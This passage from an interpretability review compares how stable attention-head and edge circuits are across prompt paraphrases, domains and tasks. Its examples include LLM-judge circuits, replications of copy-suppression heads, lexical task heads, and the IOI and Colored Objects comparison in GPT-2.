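A model with few usable connections might have to reuse the same ones for every wording. Wu and colleagues tested this on transformers that Leo Gao and colleagues had trained on code while keeping most weights at zero. In one task, the model had to close text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it had to continue correctly after `else` or `elif`, two Python keywords that need different punctuation. The templates were different pieces of code, such as a print statement or a loop.

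All the circuits contained about 5.2% of a model's edges. The average Jaccard indices between templates were:

| Model | Quotation marks | `else` and `elif` |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Dense, with test loss close to the 3.7-million model's | 0.369 | 0.393 |

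Among these sparse models, overlap between templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell. Overlap between the two tasks also rose, to a level comparable to that between the quotation-mark templates. If the model had merged its methods for one task, that would not obviously explain why circuits from the other task became more similar too. A simpler explanation is that all the circuits had fewer connections to draw on.

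The dense model also had more overlap than its sparse counterpart on quotation marks, and almost the same overlap on `else` and `elif`. Making the weights sparse therefore did not by itself increase the overlap between templates. Zeroing many of the activations as well lowered the overlap further in most cases.

### Rewording the instructions to a judge

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied language models that rate texts on a scale from 1 to 5. They found circuits using Haklay and colleagues' position-aware version of edge attribution patching. They then repeated the search with paraphrased instructions for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The tasks were to rate how grammatical a sentence is, how similar two sentences are, and whether one sentence follows from another.

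The first paraphrase changed only the instruction, from "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." The second also changed the labels in the prompt, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:". The texts to be judged stayed the same.

Feldhus and colleagues also split the original prompts into random halves and compared the circuits from each half to measure resampling variation. The table shows Jaccard indices, as percentages, for the top 100 edges. The second number in each paraphrase column is the overlap between components (heads and MLPs).

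| Model and task | Random halves: edges | Instruction reworded: edges / components | Labels also renamed: edges / components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, grammar | 75.6 | 67.6 / 75.6 | 50.0 / 65.5 |
| Qwen, similarity | 75.2 | 59.6 / 73.6 | 31.6 / 50.6 |
| Qwen, entailment | 61.7 | 74.0 / 82.7 | 48.2 / 55.1 |
| Gemma, grammar | 34.9 | 56.2 / 63.4 | 34.1 / 56.1 |
| Gemma, similarity | 77.2 | 59.4 / 61.3 | 45.6 / 60.0 |
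| Gemma, entailment | 64.8 | 53.6 / 57.7 | 43.1 / 61.5 |
| Mean | 64.9 | 61.7 / 69.1 | 42.1 / 58.1 |

On average, rewording the instruction changed the circuit's edges about as much as taking a different half of the data. Renaming the labels changed them considerably more. The comparison with data halves slightly understates the effect of rewording, because each half has fewer prompts than the full dataset and so gives a noisier circuit.

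Different judging tasks shared 24% to 49% of their edges, so by this measure a task with renamed labels can look like a different task. The lowest edge overlap was 17.7%, for Qwen's top 50 edges on the similarity task, where component overlap was still 45.1%. Feldhus and colleagues write that component overlap stayed above 45% in every case, but their results include one exception, 38.5% for Gemma's top 50 edges on the grammar task.

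The components were more stable than the edges, but partly because of how overlap is measured. There are far fewer components than edges, so two random circuits will share a larger fraction of them. In a related test of two attribution methods, 99% of random comparisons had an overlap below about 10% for components and well under 1% for edges. Even an overlap of 38.5% is far above both thresholds.

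The result is compatible with the near-zero overlap that Wu and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement. Their templates changed which noun the verb agrees with, while the judge paraphrases changed neither the judged text nor the required rating. Feldhus and colleagues also averaged over many prompts before choosing edges, which removes noise that remains in single-prompt circuits. Wu and colleagues did not report component overlap, so the two groups of subject-verb templates might still use many of the same heads.

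### Choosing among paraphrases

Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, searched for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt and found that such circuits can be quite noisy. In GPT-2 small, a 1,000-edge circuit found from a single IOI prompt recovered less than half of the model's performance on that prompt. A circuit found from many prompts recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the whole dataset.

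In one example, EAP-IG failed to find a faithful circuit from the prompt itself, but circuits found from other versions of the prompt worked well on the original. Wu and Barez turned this into a method called best-of-N sampling:

1. Write several paraphrases of the prompt.
2. Use EAP-IG to score the edges separately for the original and each paraphrase.
3. Build one circuit from each set of scores.
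4. Test all of them on the original prompt and keep the most faithful one.

They measured faithfulness as

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{b - m}{b - b'}\right|,\, 1\right),$$

where $m$, $b$ and $b'$ have the same meaning as in Hanna and colleagues' faithfulness ratio. The score is 1 for a perfect match, and circuits that do better than the model lose as much as those that do worse.

On multiple-choice exam questions, with paraphrases written by GPT-4o, this method reached an average score of 0.6 using 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With edge scores from the original question alone, it took 51.7% of the edges to reach the same average. Averaging the edge scores over all the versions did no better than using the original question's scores alone, possibly because it gave too little weight to edges that mattered only for the original wording. For IOI, the "paraphrases" were nine other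 prompts drawn at random from the dataset, so that test mixes resampling with rewording.

Keeping the best of ten circuits could favor ones that match the model by coincidence, but one check suggests that coincidence is not the whole explanation. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, zeroing gender-related features from the best circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for features from the worst.

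In one IOI example with 500 edges per circuit, 66 edges appeared in every circuit, including one built from 1,000 prompts. Another 23 were missing only from the circuit for the original prompt. A comparison based on that circuit alone would have counted these 23 edges as a difference between the original prompt and all the others, though they may be missing because of noise in the original prompt's scores. But random noise alone would not explain why the subject-verb agreement prompts sorted by template.

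### What edge scores say about heads

A head can remain equally important while its strongest edges change. With EAP, the estimated effect of the whole head is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges:

$$s(h) = \sum_v s(h \to v),$$

where $v$ runs over all the components that can read the head's output, including the final logits. Suppose that under one wording, head A has a score of 0.6 on its edge to head B and 0.4 on its edge to head C, and that another wording reverses the two. The total is 1.0 both times. If a circuit includes only edges that score above 0.5, it contains A → B under the first wording and A → C under the second. The edge overlap is zero, although head A is just as important as before.

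The cutoff makes this worse when many edges have similar scores, because small changes then determine which edges are included. Selective contribution scaling also makes it worse, because minor edges account for a larger share of the total on prompts with a weak response. The opposite error can also occur when a head has several strong edges whose positive and negative scores cancel in its total.

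A real change in the route signals take through the model can look the same as these artifacts. ACC++ found that head 9.9 receives different signals in the two name orders but copies the correct name in both. If most of the shared edges disappear, different heads might now control where 9.9 attends, while the effect of removing 9.9 changes little.

Gradient-based scores also don't show how large that effect would be, because they estimate the effect of patching from an altered prompt, not of mean ablation. The gradients are also computed with the head still working, so they can largely miss compensation by backup heads.

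The estimates can also vary more between prompts than the true effects do. Méloux and colleagues compared EAP scores with exact edge ablations on individual IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean) was consistently higher for the EAP scores, so some of the apparent sensitivity to the prompt came from the approximation.

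Feldhus and colleagues found a larger gap between estimates and real patching on the entailment task. They compared their top 200 edges with those from ACDC, an older method that patches each edge in turn and discards it if performance hardly changes. On the same ten pairs of prompts, edge overlap was 3% in Qwen and 2% in Gemma, and component overlap was 16% and 31%. With so few prompts and different rules for selecting edges, this does not show which list is better. But changing the method altered the edges far more than any of the paraphrases had.

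Testing whether a head's importance depends on wording therefore requires ablating the head itself on each template. The two groups of subject-verb templates would be a good place to start, because their edges differ so sharply. If ablating the same heads caused similar drops in both groups, the difference would lie in the connections between the heads, whereas different drops would suggest that the edge differences reflect a change in which heads matter.

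## Repeating published head findings in new domains and prompting styles

Several teams have retested published claims about particular heads on new prompts. They have most often retested a claim about prompts that contradict something the model has learned.

### Two heads that suppress a false statement

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can either recall the fact, "Apple", or copy the false answer, "Google". It gave the false answer a higher probability than the fact on 96% of 10,000 such prompts, built from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs facts with plausible falsehoods.

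To find the heads responsible, they converted each head's output at the last token directly into logits and compared the logits of the two answers. Heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10 strongly favored the false answer. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favored the true answer and supplied almost 70% of its total support from heads. Both attended mainly to the false answer, so they helped the true answer by lowering the false one's logit.

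All six heads belong to the IOI circuit, where the first three are name movers, 10.10 is a backup name mover, and the last two are negative name movers. The six heads seem to have much the same roles here with companies and countries.

Ablating heads 10.7 and 11.10 together lowered the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues also strengthened the two heads by multiplying their attention from the last token to the false answer by five, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening three heads in the same way raised it from 30% to 50%.

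### New wording and a newer model

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that GPT-2 small correctly completed only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts without the false statement. The prompts were supposed to cover only facts that the model could complete this way. The main results held up on a corrected set of 6,098 prompts.

The team then tried other opening words in place of "Redefine". They also tried asking a question instead of repeating the sentence, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". They call the fivefold boost to heads 10.7 and 11.10 an ablation, although it strengthens the heads. The percentages in the table are shares of the prompts on which the model gave one of the two answers. The last column, calculated from the team's counts, shows how much the boost multiplied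 the odds of a true answer (true answers divided by false ones).

| Prompt | True answers, normal model | True answers, heads boosted | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 5.0% | 46.2% | 16 |
| Assess | 6.4% | 49.1% | 14 |
| Fact Check | 3.4% | 32.1% | 13 |
| Review | 1.9% | 30.8% | 23 |
| Validate | 6.3% | 50.2% | 15 |
| Verify | 4.3% | 42.7% | 17 |
| Redefine, with a question | 49.8% | 94.0% | 16 |

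The boost raised the odds by a similar factor for most prompts, and by the most for "Review", which still had the lowest percentage afterward. The opening word mainly changed how strongly the model preferred the false answer before the boost. Dotsinski and colleagues instead conclude that the effect of the boost depends largely on the opening word, because the gap between words widens from about 4 percentage points to 19.

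The 94% figure for questions overstates the improvement because it excludes prompts on which the model gave neither answer. After the boost, GPT-2 small did this on 1,403 of the 4,329 question prompts. False answers fell by 1,996, but true answers rose by only 593, to 64% of all the prompts. We would expect this if the heads suppress copying but don't help recall the fact. The question set also contains some different facts, so the format alone does not explain the normal model's jump from 5% to 49.8%.

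Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested nine more openings, including "Repeat" and "This is true". The important heads in GPT-2 small always favored the same answer as before, and their strength varied only to a limited degree. Boosting them still helped when the team rewrote the sentences, for example as "Many people know" followed by the subject and a second sentence about it. When the statement in the prompt was true, however, the same heads suppressed the true answer. They therefore don't detect falsehoods, and "copy suppression" describes them better than "factual recall", the label that Ortu and colleagues had used. (The two replications share a co-author, Maria Heuss, so they are not fully independent.)

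The finding carried over less well to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favored the false answer, but support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Switching off the first head, or boosting the two that most favored the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. This multiplies the odds of a true answer by about 1.6, compared with 2.3 for the original Pythia-6.9B result, which was also fairly modest. The mechanism in Llama may involve more heads, or reading logits directly from head outputs may miss the important ones.

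Wording can shift the baseline much further in newer models. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements about capital cities and varied only the question that followed. The largest change in the share of memorized answers was 95 percentage points, in Qwen3-14B. They did not test individual heads, but when baselines vary this much, the percentage of true answers after an intervention is weak evidence of a head's effect unless the percentage before it is known.

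### Subject domains and leaked answers

Dotsinski and colleagues also used an automatic classifier to sort the original GPT-2 prompts into 26 subject domains. "Autos and Vehicles" and "Computers and Electronics" together made up more than half of the data. Boosting heads 10.7 and 11.10 made the model mostly give the true answer in these two domains and in "Internet and Telecom", but it still mostly gave the false answer in every other domain.

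Almost all the prompts in the two large domains ask which company makes a product, and the product's name usually begins with the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". The prompt therefore contains the true answer as well as the false one. Once the boosted heads suppress the false answer, the model can copy the true one. Prompts in "Arts and Entertainment" tend to ask for a celebrity's citizenship or a film's original language, which the model has to recall. The leaked answers also cast doubt on a second finding of the original study, that the model stores the fact at the subject's position in the prompt. In "Arts and Entertainment", neither answer had a high logit at that position.

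Dotsinski and colleagues take the failures as evidence that different domains rely on different heads. That may be partly true, since the heads with the largest contributions differed between domains, but only slightly. Boosting the same heads could also have the same effect in every domain and still not bring true answers to a majority in some of them. If the boost multiplies the odds of a true answer by 16, a domain that starts with 10% true answers ends up at 64%, while one that starts with 2% reaches only about 25%. The scarce domains showed higher logits for the false answer throughout the network, which suggests that they started further behind. Comparing the change in logit difference in each domain, with the leaked answers removed, would help separate the two explanations.

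A second dataset, MQuAKE, mostly covers entertainment, sports and government. Filtering left only 228 usable prompts, so the results are tentative. The boost had little effect in most domains, and in "People and Society" the number of false answers rose, which a low starting point cannot explain. In "Computers and Electronics", true answers rose from 2 of 9 to 8 of 9. Campregher and colleagues likewise found that the heads' effects vary between domains, more so in Pythia-6.9B than in GPT-2 small.

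### Longer false statements

A head's effect can also reverse when the prompt changes. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, ablated heads in Google's Gemma-2b on questions about capitals. One set of prompts gave the false claim in a single sentence, and the other gave it in a coherent passage with supporting detail. They list the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer with the single sentence. With the passage, removing two of these heads lowered that probability. Removing head 9.3 changed it by +0.13 with the sentence and −0.17 with the passage, and removing head 13.5 changed it by +0.11 and −0.13.

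Li and colleagues also found that heads chosen by an earlier method on world capitals worked for official languages but not for company headquarters. Their own method keeps only heads whose effect never changes sign between kinds of conflict. With about five heads chosen on capitals alone, it raised Gemma's accuracy on company headquarters from 0.7% to 60.0% with a single false sentence and from 0% to 59.3% with a passage. Part of the gain comes from running the model twice and using the heads' outputs from the first run to steer the second. With only one run, accuracy reached 36.2% and 38.9%, respectively. Still, testing heads on several kinds of prompt before choosing them seems to help them transfer to new subjects.

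Some kinds of head may transfer between tasks better than others. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studied prompts that include some wrong worked examples. In Qwen3-4B, two tasks shared 10 of their top 20 "susceptible" heads, which act in late layers where the model resolves the conflict. They shared only 4 of their top 20 "vulnerability" heads, whose attention is sensitive to the conflicting examples. Ablating the top ten susceptible heads identified on one task also improved performance on the other, by 3.80% on average across models.

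### Lexical task heads

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, ICML 2026) found heads that recur under very different prompts. The study compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with worked examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". It covered 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and 17 simple tasks, including antonyms, translation and naming a product's maker. Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt, differing by up to a factor of four for antonyms in Llama-3.1-8B.

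Yang and colleagues converted each head's output into vocabulary tokens and looked for words that describe the task. A head counts as a lexical task head for a prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on a list of these words, such as "city" or "capital" for the capitals task. It counts for a prompting style if it meets this test on at least 10% of the prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 16.25 produced "cities" for both prompts about Japan. The version with worked examples never mentions cities, so the head cannot have copied the word. The same head produced "companies" on prompts about a product's maker.

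They identified the heads separately for each style, using prompts that the model answered correctly. On average, the two styles shared 73% of a task's lexical task heads. The cutoff is lenient, since a head that names the task on 10% of instructions and 90% of worked examples counts as shared. The word lists are subjective, but lists written by three other language models led to similar heads.

A causal test checked whether the shared heads also do the same work:

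1. The team averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts in one style. Averaging keeps the information about the task but removes the answer to any particular prompt.
2. They inserted the averages into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which do not specify a task, and multiplied them by a range of scaling factors.
3. They compared the gain in accuracy for averages taken from worked examples and from different wordings of the instructions.

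The gains were similar whichever style the averages came from. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not produce these gains, even though the two tasks share some heads. The intervention recovered between 10% and 90% of performance depending on the task, so some tasks must rely mostly on other parts of the model. It also recovered 12% to 50% on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located. With a moderate boost to the "Python" heads, the model wrote Python 90% of the time on prompts that called for JavaScript.

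These tests show that the heads' output can supply a missing task. They don't show how much accuracy would fall without the heads.

### Activation strength and wrong answers

Yang and colleagues argue that a badly worded prompt often activates the right heads too weakly. Successful prompts activated more of the shared heads than failed ones did, and the heads' output vectors were longer on average. Adding worked examples had the same effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the strength of their output.

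To test whether strength matters causally, the team took prompts that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the lexical task heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from correct prompts. This corrected some of the answers. As the scaling factor rose, more of the later "retrieval heads", which output the answer, produced the right word. The lexical task heads therefore seem to signal which fact about the subject the later heads should retrieve. However, the test changes the content of the outputs as well as their strength, and the scaling can exceed what a prompt would normally produce. A correction shows that a stronger signal is enough to fix the answer, but the original failure could still have had another cause.

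Some failures occurred because the examples also fit a competing task. After the examples "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model completed "Bluesmobile:" with "America" instead of the maker, "Dodge". The second example is ambiguous because North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country. Such examples weakened the heads for naming a maker and strengthened those for naming a country. In a similar test with pairs of numbers, the model chose the even number 94% of the time when the examples were clear, but never when the even number also came first in each example.

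### Why one finding carried over better

Yang and colleagues found that lexical task heads recur across prompting styles, while Dotsinski and colleagues found that boosting two copy-suppression heads stops working in many domains. These findings differ less than they seem to, because the studies changed different things. Yang and colleagues changed how the prompt presents a task but not the task itself, and when they compared unrelated tasks, the heads often differed too. Dotsinski and colleagues changed the domain, for example from a car's maker to an actor's citizenship, which changes the fact the model has to retrieve and in that sense changes the task. When they changed only the opening word, boosting the two heads still worked.

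The measures also differ, since a head can count as a lexical task head even if its output barely affects the answer. The domain test required two fixed heads, boosted by one fixed amount, to overturn the model's answer, which also depends on every other component. Yang and colleagues searched for heads again in each style and tried a range of strengths, so their finding had more chances to hold.

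An earlier comparison of the same two prompting styles shows that the method of finding heads matters a lot. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked for function-vector heads, whose combined output can make a model perform a task. They inserted each head's average output from good prompts into uninformative ones, then ranked the heads by the average increase in the probability of the right answer across about 50 tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues' main model, instructions and worked examples shared only 4 of their top 20 heads. These function-vector heads are also mostly different from the lexical task heads.

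An overlap of 4 out of 20 is still about ten times what chance would give among 1,024 heads. Comparing only the top 20 may also understate what the styles have in common, because the effect of instructions was spread more thinly over many heads. Heads found with instructions were of some use for worked examples, more than heads found with worked examples were for instructions. The same change of prompting style can therefore keep or replace most of the important heads, depending on whether "important" means naming the task or raising the probability of the right answer.

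## Comparing head rankings across tasks: the Colored Objects study

The replications tested already labeled heads on new prompts. A more demanding comparison repeats the whole search for important heads on another task and checks whether it finds the same ones. Merullo and colleagues made the first detailed comparison of this kind, in the study that reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium. They argued that if a model handled every task with a different set of heads, a circuit for each task would leave researchers no better off than having the full model.

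### The task and its circuit

The second task, Colored Objects, comes from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each prompt begins with a worked example, made up of a list of three colored objects on a table, a question about the color of one of them, and the answer. A second list of three objects follows, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", then a question about the color of the pencil. The prompt ends where the answer should come. There are 17 possible objects and eight colors, and no object or color occurs twice in the same list.

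GPT-2 small does this task poorly, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads in 24 layers. On 1,000 prompts it always named one of the three colors in the second list, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On IOI, the other task in the comparison, it preferred the right name on every prompt.

The Colored Objects study repeated Wang and colleagues' path patching on each task. It worked backwards, patching paths first to the logits, then to the queries of the mover heads, and then to the values of the heads that influence those queries. For Colored Objects, the replacement outputs came from prompts that differed only in which object the question named.

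The IOI and Colored Objects circuits both start with duplicate token and induction heads and end with mover heads, which copy names in IOI and colors in Colored Objects. They differ in the heads between these. In IOI, inhibition heads (the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small) make the movers attend less to the repeated name. In Colored Objects, the repeated word, "pencil", shows where the answer is, and "content gatherer" heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 pass this information to the movers. These heads attend from the end of the prompt mainly to "pencil" and "color" in the question.

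When the team blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. Blocking the same attention in three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%. Blocking only the content gatherers' attention to "pencil" lowered accuracy about as much as blocking their attention to the whole question, but blocking only their attention to "color" did not lower it, even though they attend strongly to that word. The worked example already shows that the answer is a color.

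### The 78% overlap

Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads by importance and found that the IOI and Colored Objects circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and a negative mover head appear only in the IOI circuit, and the three content gatherers appear only in the Colored Objects circuit. The 32 heads are therefore the union of the two circuits, and 78% is their Jaccard index. The IOI circuit therefore has 29 heads and the Colored Objects circuit has 28. Two random sets of those sizes would share about two heads, so chance cannot explain the overlap.

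But the figure counts a shared head the same way whether it is essential to both tasks or only to one. Merullo and colleagues' more detailed results show large differences:

| Heads | In IOI | In Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| 15.14 | Mover head | Most important mover head, with 28% of the logit difference |
| 18.5 | Mover head, much more important than in Colored Objects | Mover head with a smaller contribution |
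| 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 | Steer the movers away from the repeated name | Replacing their output improves the logit difference by about 1–3% |
| 19.1 | Lowers the subject's logit; largest effect of any head | About 1% of the logit difference |
| 11.6, 11.7, 12.15 | Not in the circuit | Tell the movers which object the question is about |

The inhibition heads help on IOI but do slight harm on Colored Objects. There, head 12.3 attends to the three colors in the list and to the answer of the worked example. It attends to the wrong colors no more than to the right color, so its signal can't help the mover heads select the right one. The colors in the list need not have appeared before, so the head must respond to something besides repetition.

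Head 19.1, the negative mover, puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt and typically less than 5% on the colors. Researchers often take attention to the first token as a sign that a head is idle. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that in OLMo, a model trained without a special start token, the first token still receives attention when the words are shuffled, so this kind of attention need not reflect what the first word means.

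The seven unshared heads also matter more than their number suggests. The IOI circuit contains 25 of the 28 Colored Objects heads. The three it lacks are the content gatherers, and blocking them from attending to the question reduces the full model to chance accuracy. The IOI circuit would presumably also perform at chance if run alone on Colored Objects.

### Forcing the heads to attend to the wrong colors

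Merullo and colleagues suspected that the inhibition heads and the negative mover could work on Colored Objects as they do on IOI if they attended to the right tokens. To test this, they overrode the attention of heads 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 and 19.1 at the end of the prompt, so that each head split its attention equally between the two wrong colors ("black" and "yellow" in the pencil example). The rest of the model ran as usual.

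| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

With all four heads forced, the model made no mistakes on prompts it had previously answered correctly. The negative mover's effect is easy to explain, because this head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. In IOI, the inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the movers attend, and the movers' attention shifted here too. On the prompts the model had already answered correctly, the movers' attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right color rose by 2.7%, and their contribution to the logit difference roughly tripled. Across all heads outside the intervention, those with a larger original effect on the logits also tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.69). Head 12.3 also affects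 the logits directly, but not enough to account for the improvement.

The experiment shows that the route from the inhibition heads to the movers still works in a very different kind of text. The 93.7% does not mean that GPT-2 medium can nearly do the task on its own, because the researchers had to know the right color to choose the wrong ones, and picking among three colors is easy once the model receives a strong signal against two of them. The experiment would be stronger with a control that forced other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colors.

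Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model cannot produce the right signal early enough. The content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so information about which object the question names may not be complete when the inhibition heads run. Head 12.3 cannot read the output of 12.15, because heads in the same layer work independently. If the speculation is right, a deeper model with similar heads in later layers might not need the intervention.

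### What a head can do and what it does

The experiment separates two properties that a label such as "inhibition head" combines. An importance score measures how much a head contributes on a set of prompts with its own attention pattern. Forcing its attention measures its capacity, which is what it would contribute under a pattern $a$ that the researcher chooses:

$$C(h, a) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathrm{LD}_{h:a}(x) - \mathrm{LD}(x)\right],$$

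where $\mathrm{LD}_{h:a}(x)$ is the logit difference when head $h$ has attention pattern $a$. The same definition works for a group of heads. On Colored Objects the inhibition heads have slightly negative importance but a large positive capacity when they attend to the wrong colors. A low score on a task is therefore weak evidence that a head can't play its usual role there, and a successful intervention is weak evidence that it normally does.

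Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a stronger warning about interventions. They patched single directions within a component's output instead of changing a whole head. A direction that changes the model's output when patched can be the sum of two others. The first tracks the relevant information but never affects the output, and the second could affect the output but is normally dormant. Patching along the sum uses the variation in the first to activate the second. On IOI, they found such a direction in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit, yet patching it made the layer appear to encode the position of the names. The inhibition heads do affect the movers on ordinary IOI prompts, so Merullo and colleagues' result is not necessarily this kind of illusion. But in both cases, the change in output shows a pathway that the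 model can use and may not use without the intervention.

Capacity can also be estimated from a head's weights. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, calculate

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U,$$

where $E$ contains the token embeddings, $W_{VO}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $U$ is the unembedding matrix. Each entry of $M$ estimates how much the head would raise the logit of one token if it attended to another. A name-copying head should give the highest score in each name's row to the name itself.

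In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between these estimates and the heads' actual outputs was 0.95 for name copying. For producing a word's last letter, it was 0.67 when each head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could attend to the surrounding text, so some heads may behave differently when they can attend to context. Because $M$ leaves out the query and key matrices, it can't show whether a head attends to names on a particular task.

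A head can also use only part of its capacity on a task. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) gave GPT-2 small a list of objects to buy, then repeated the list in a different order with one object left out, and the model had to name the missing object. Without any intervention, the inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects, but the model was right only 64% of the time with three objects. Setting these heads' signals according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy to 86%. In ordinary web text, the same heads were active mainly in lists and other places where a repetition would be wrong. Their role is therefore broader than avoiding the subject of a sentence, but they don't work properly on every task with a list.

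### How much the overlap can support

The 78% figure depends on the cutoff. Merullo and colleagues chose 2% because it was the lowest threshold that included all the heads they had already assigned to the two circuits. They did not count a fourth content gatherer, head 13.3, which had a weaker effect. Including it as a head specific to Colored Objects would lower the overlap to 25 of 33, or 76%. The researchers say they cannot quantify exactly how similar two circuits are, partly because the field has no clear rule for which components belong to a circuit.

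They offer two other tasks as evidence that such a high overlap is unusual. One is the greater-than task, and the other is naming a country's capital. They describe the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small as having essentially no overlap with IOI, and in GPT-2 medium they measured overlaps of 17% to 25% for the two tasks. However, these are shares of all the components in the new circuit, about half of which are MLPs, whereas the IOI and Colored Objects circuits contain only heads. The last column here counts only the heads that they list:

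| Circuit | Compared with | Shared heads | Share of all its components | Share of its heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | IOI | 3 | 17% | 33% |
| Greater-than | Colored Objects | 4 | 22% | 44% |
| Capitals | IOI and Colored Objects | 4 | 25% | 57% |
| Colored Objects | IOI | 25 | 89% | 89% |

IOI and Colored Objects still stand out, but the contrast is smaller. Even these counts are uncertain, because head 14.14 counts as shared between greater-than and Colored Objects but not between greater-than and IOI, although the study elsewhere lists it among the strongest IOI movers.

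Other pairs of tasks also overlap, so the baseline for comparison is not zero. Hanna and colleagues found node overlaps of at least about 0.25 between all the tasks they compared in GPT-2 small, although most unrelated circuits had almost no faithfulness on each other's tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared six tasks in five newer models and found that circuits made of heads and MLPs share most of their components, even when the tasks are unrelated.

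Low overlap between rankings can also be misleading. In a preliminary test, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task in larger versions of GPT-2. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet in GPT-2 XL, four of the top ten IOI heads acted as movers on both tasks, and a fifth acted as a negative mover on both. These five heads were outside the top ten for Colored Objects, perhaps because a larger model has more heads that can do the same job.

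A shared label also doesn't show that heads are interchangeable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) swapped the weights of pairs of heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They summarized the results with a silhouette score, which approaches 1 when heads with the same label are much more alike than heads with different labels. The published groups scored 0.21 for IOI in GPT-2 small but only 0.02 for Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium, compared with −0.28 for random groups on both tasks. The Colored Objects labels are better than random but do not divide the heads into clearly distinct types.

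IOI and Colored Objects prompts differ in length, format, subject and kind of answer, so any of these could explain a difference between the circuits. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, compared prompts that differ much less. Each prompt states three facts about which points in a small network are connected, then asks whether the connection in one of them, either fact 1 or fact 2, is present. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they kept the written question the same and shifted an early layer's activations by the average difference between the activations for the two questions. On all 512 prompts where the two questions have opposite answers, both models then answered the other question instead of the written one.

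The edit left fact 1 in the written question but raised fact 2's share of the response in two later heads by 69 to 97 percentage points. Restoring either head's original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer. So a head can switch almost entirely from one fact to another while contributing little to the answer, and an importance ranking would probably not show the change.

Merullo and colleagues also tested only one basic prompt format for each task, and they chose Colored Objects because it already seemed to need a similar strategy to IOI. The 78% overlap therefore doesn't estimate how much two arbitrary tasks share. Even within that format, GPT-2 medium's answers depended on the order of the colors, and mover head 19.15 was so sensitive to "brown" that it promoted this color even when it occurred only in the worked example. Removing that head might help on prompts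 with "brown" and hurt on others, but its average score over the eight colors would not show the difference.

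## Ablating one task's components and measuring the effect on another

The IOI and Colored Objects circuits have a 78% overlap, but a head can appear in both because it does work that the model needs for almost any text, such as passing each token information about the one before it. Ablating such a head damages performance on IOI, so the head gets a high importance score there, and it would probably get one on arithmetic too. A high score on one task is therefore not evidence that a head has a role specific to that task. To test for a specific role, researchers have to ablate the components that matter for one task and measure the effect on another.

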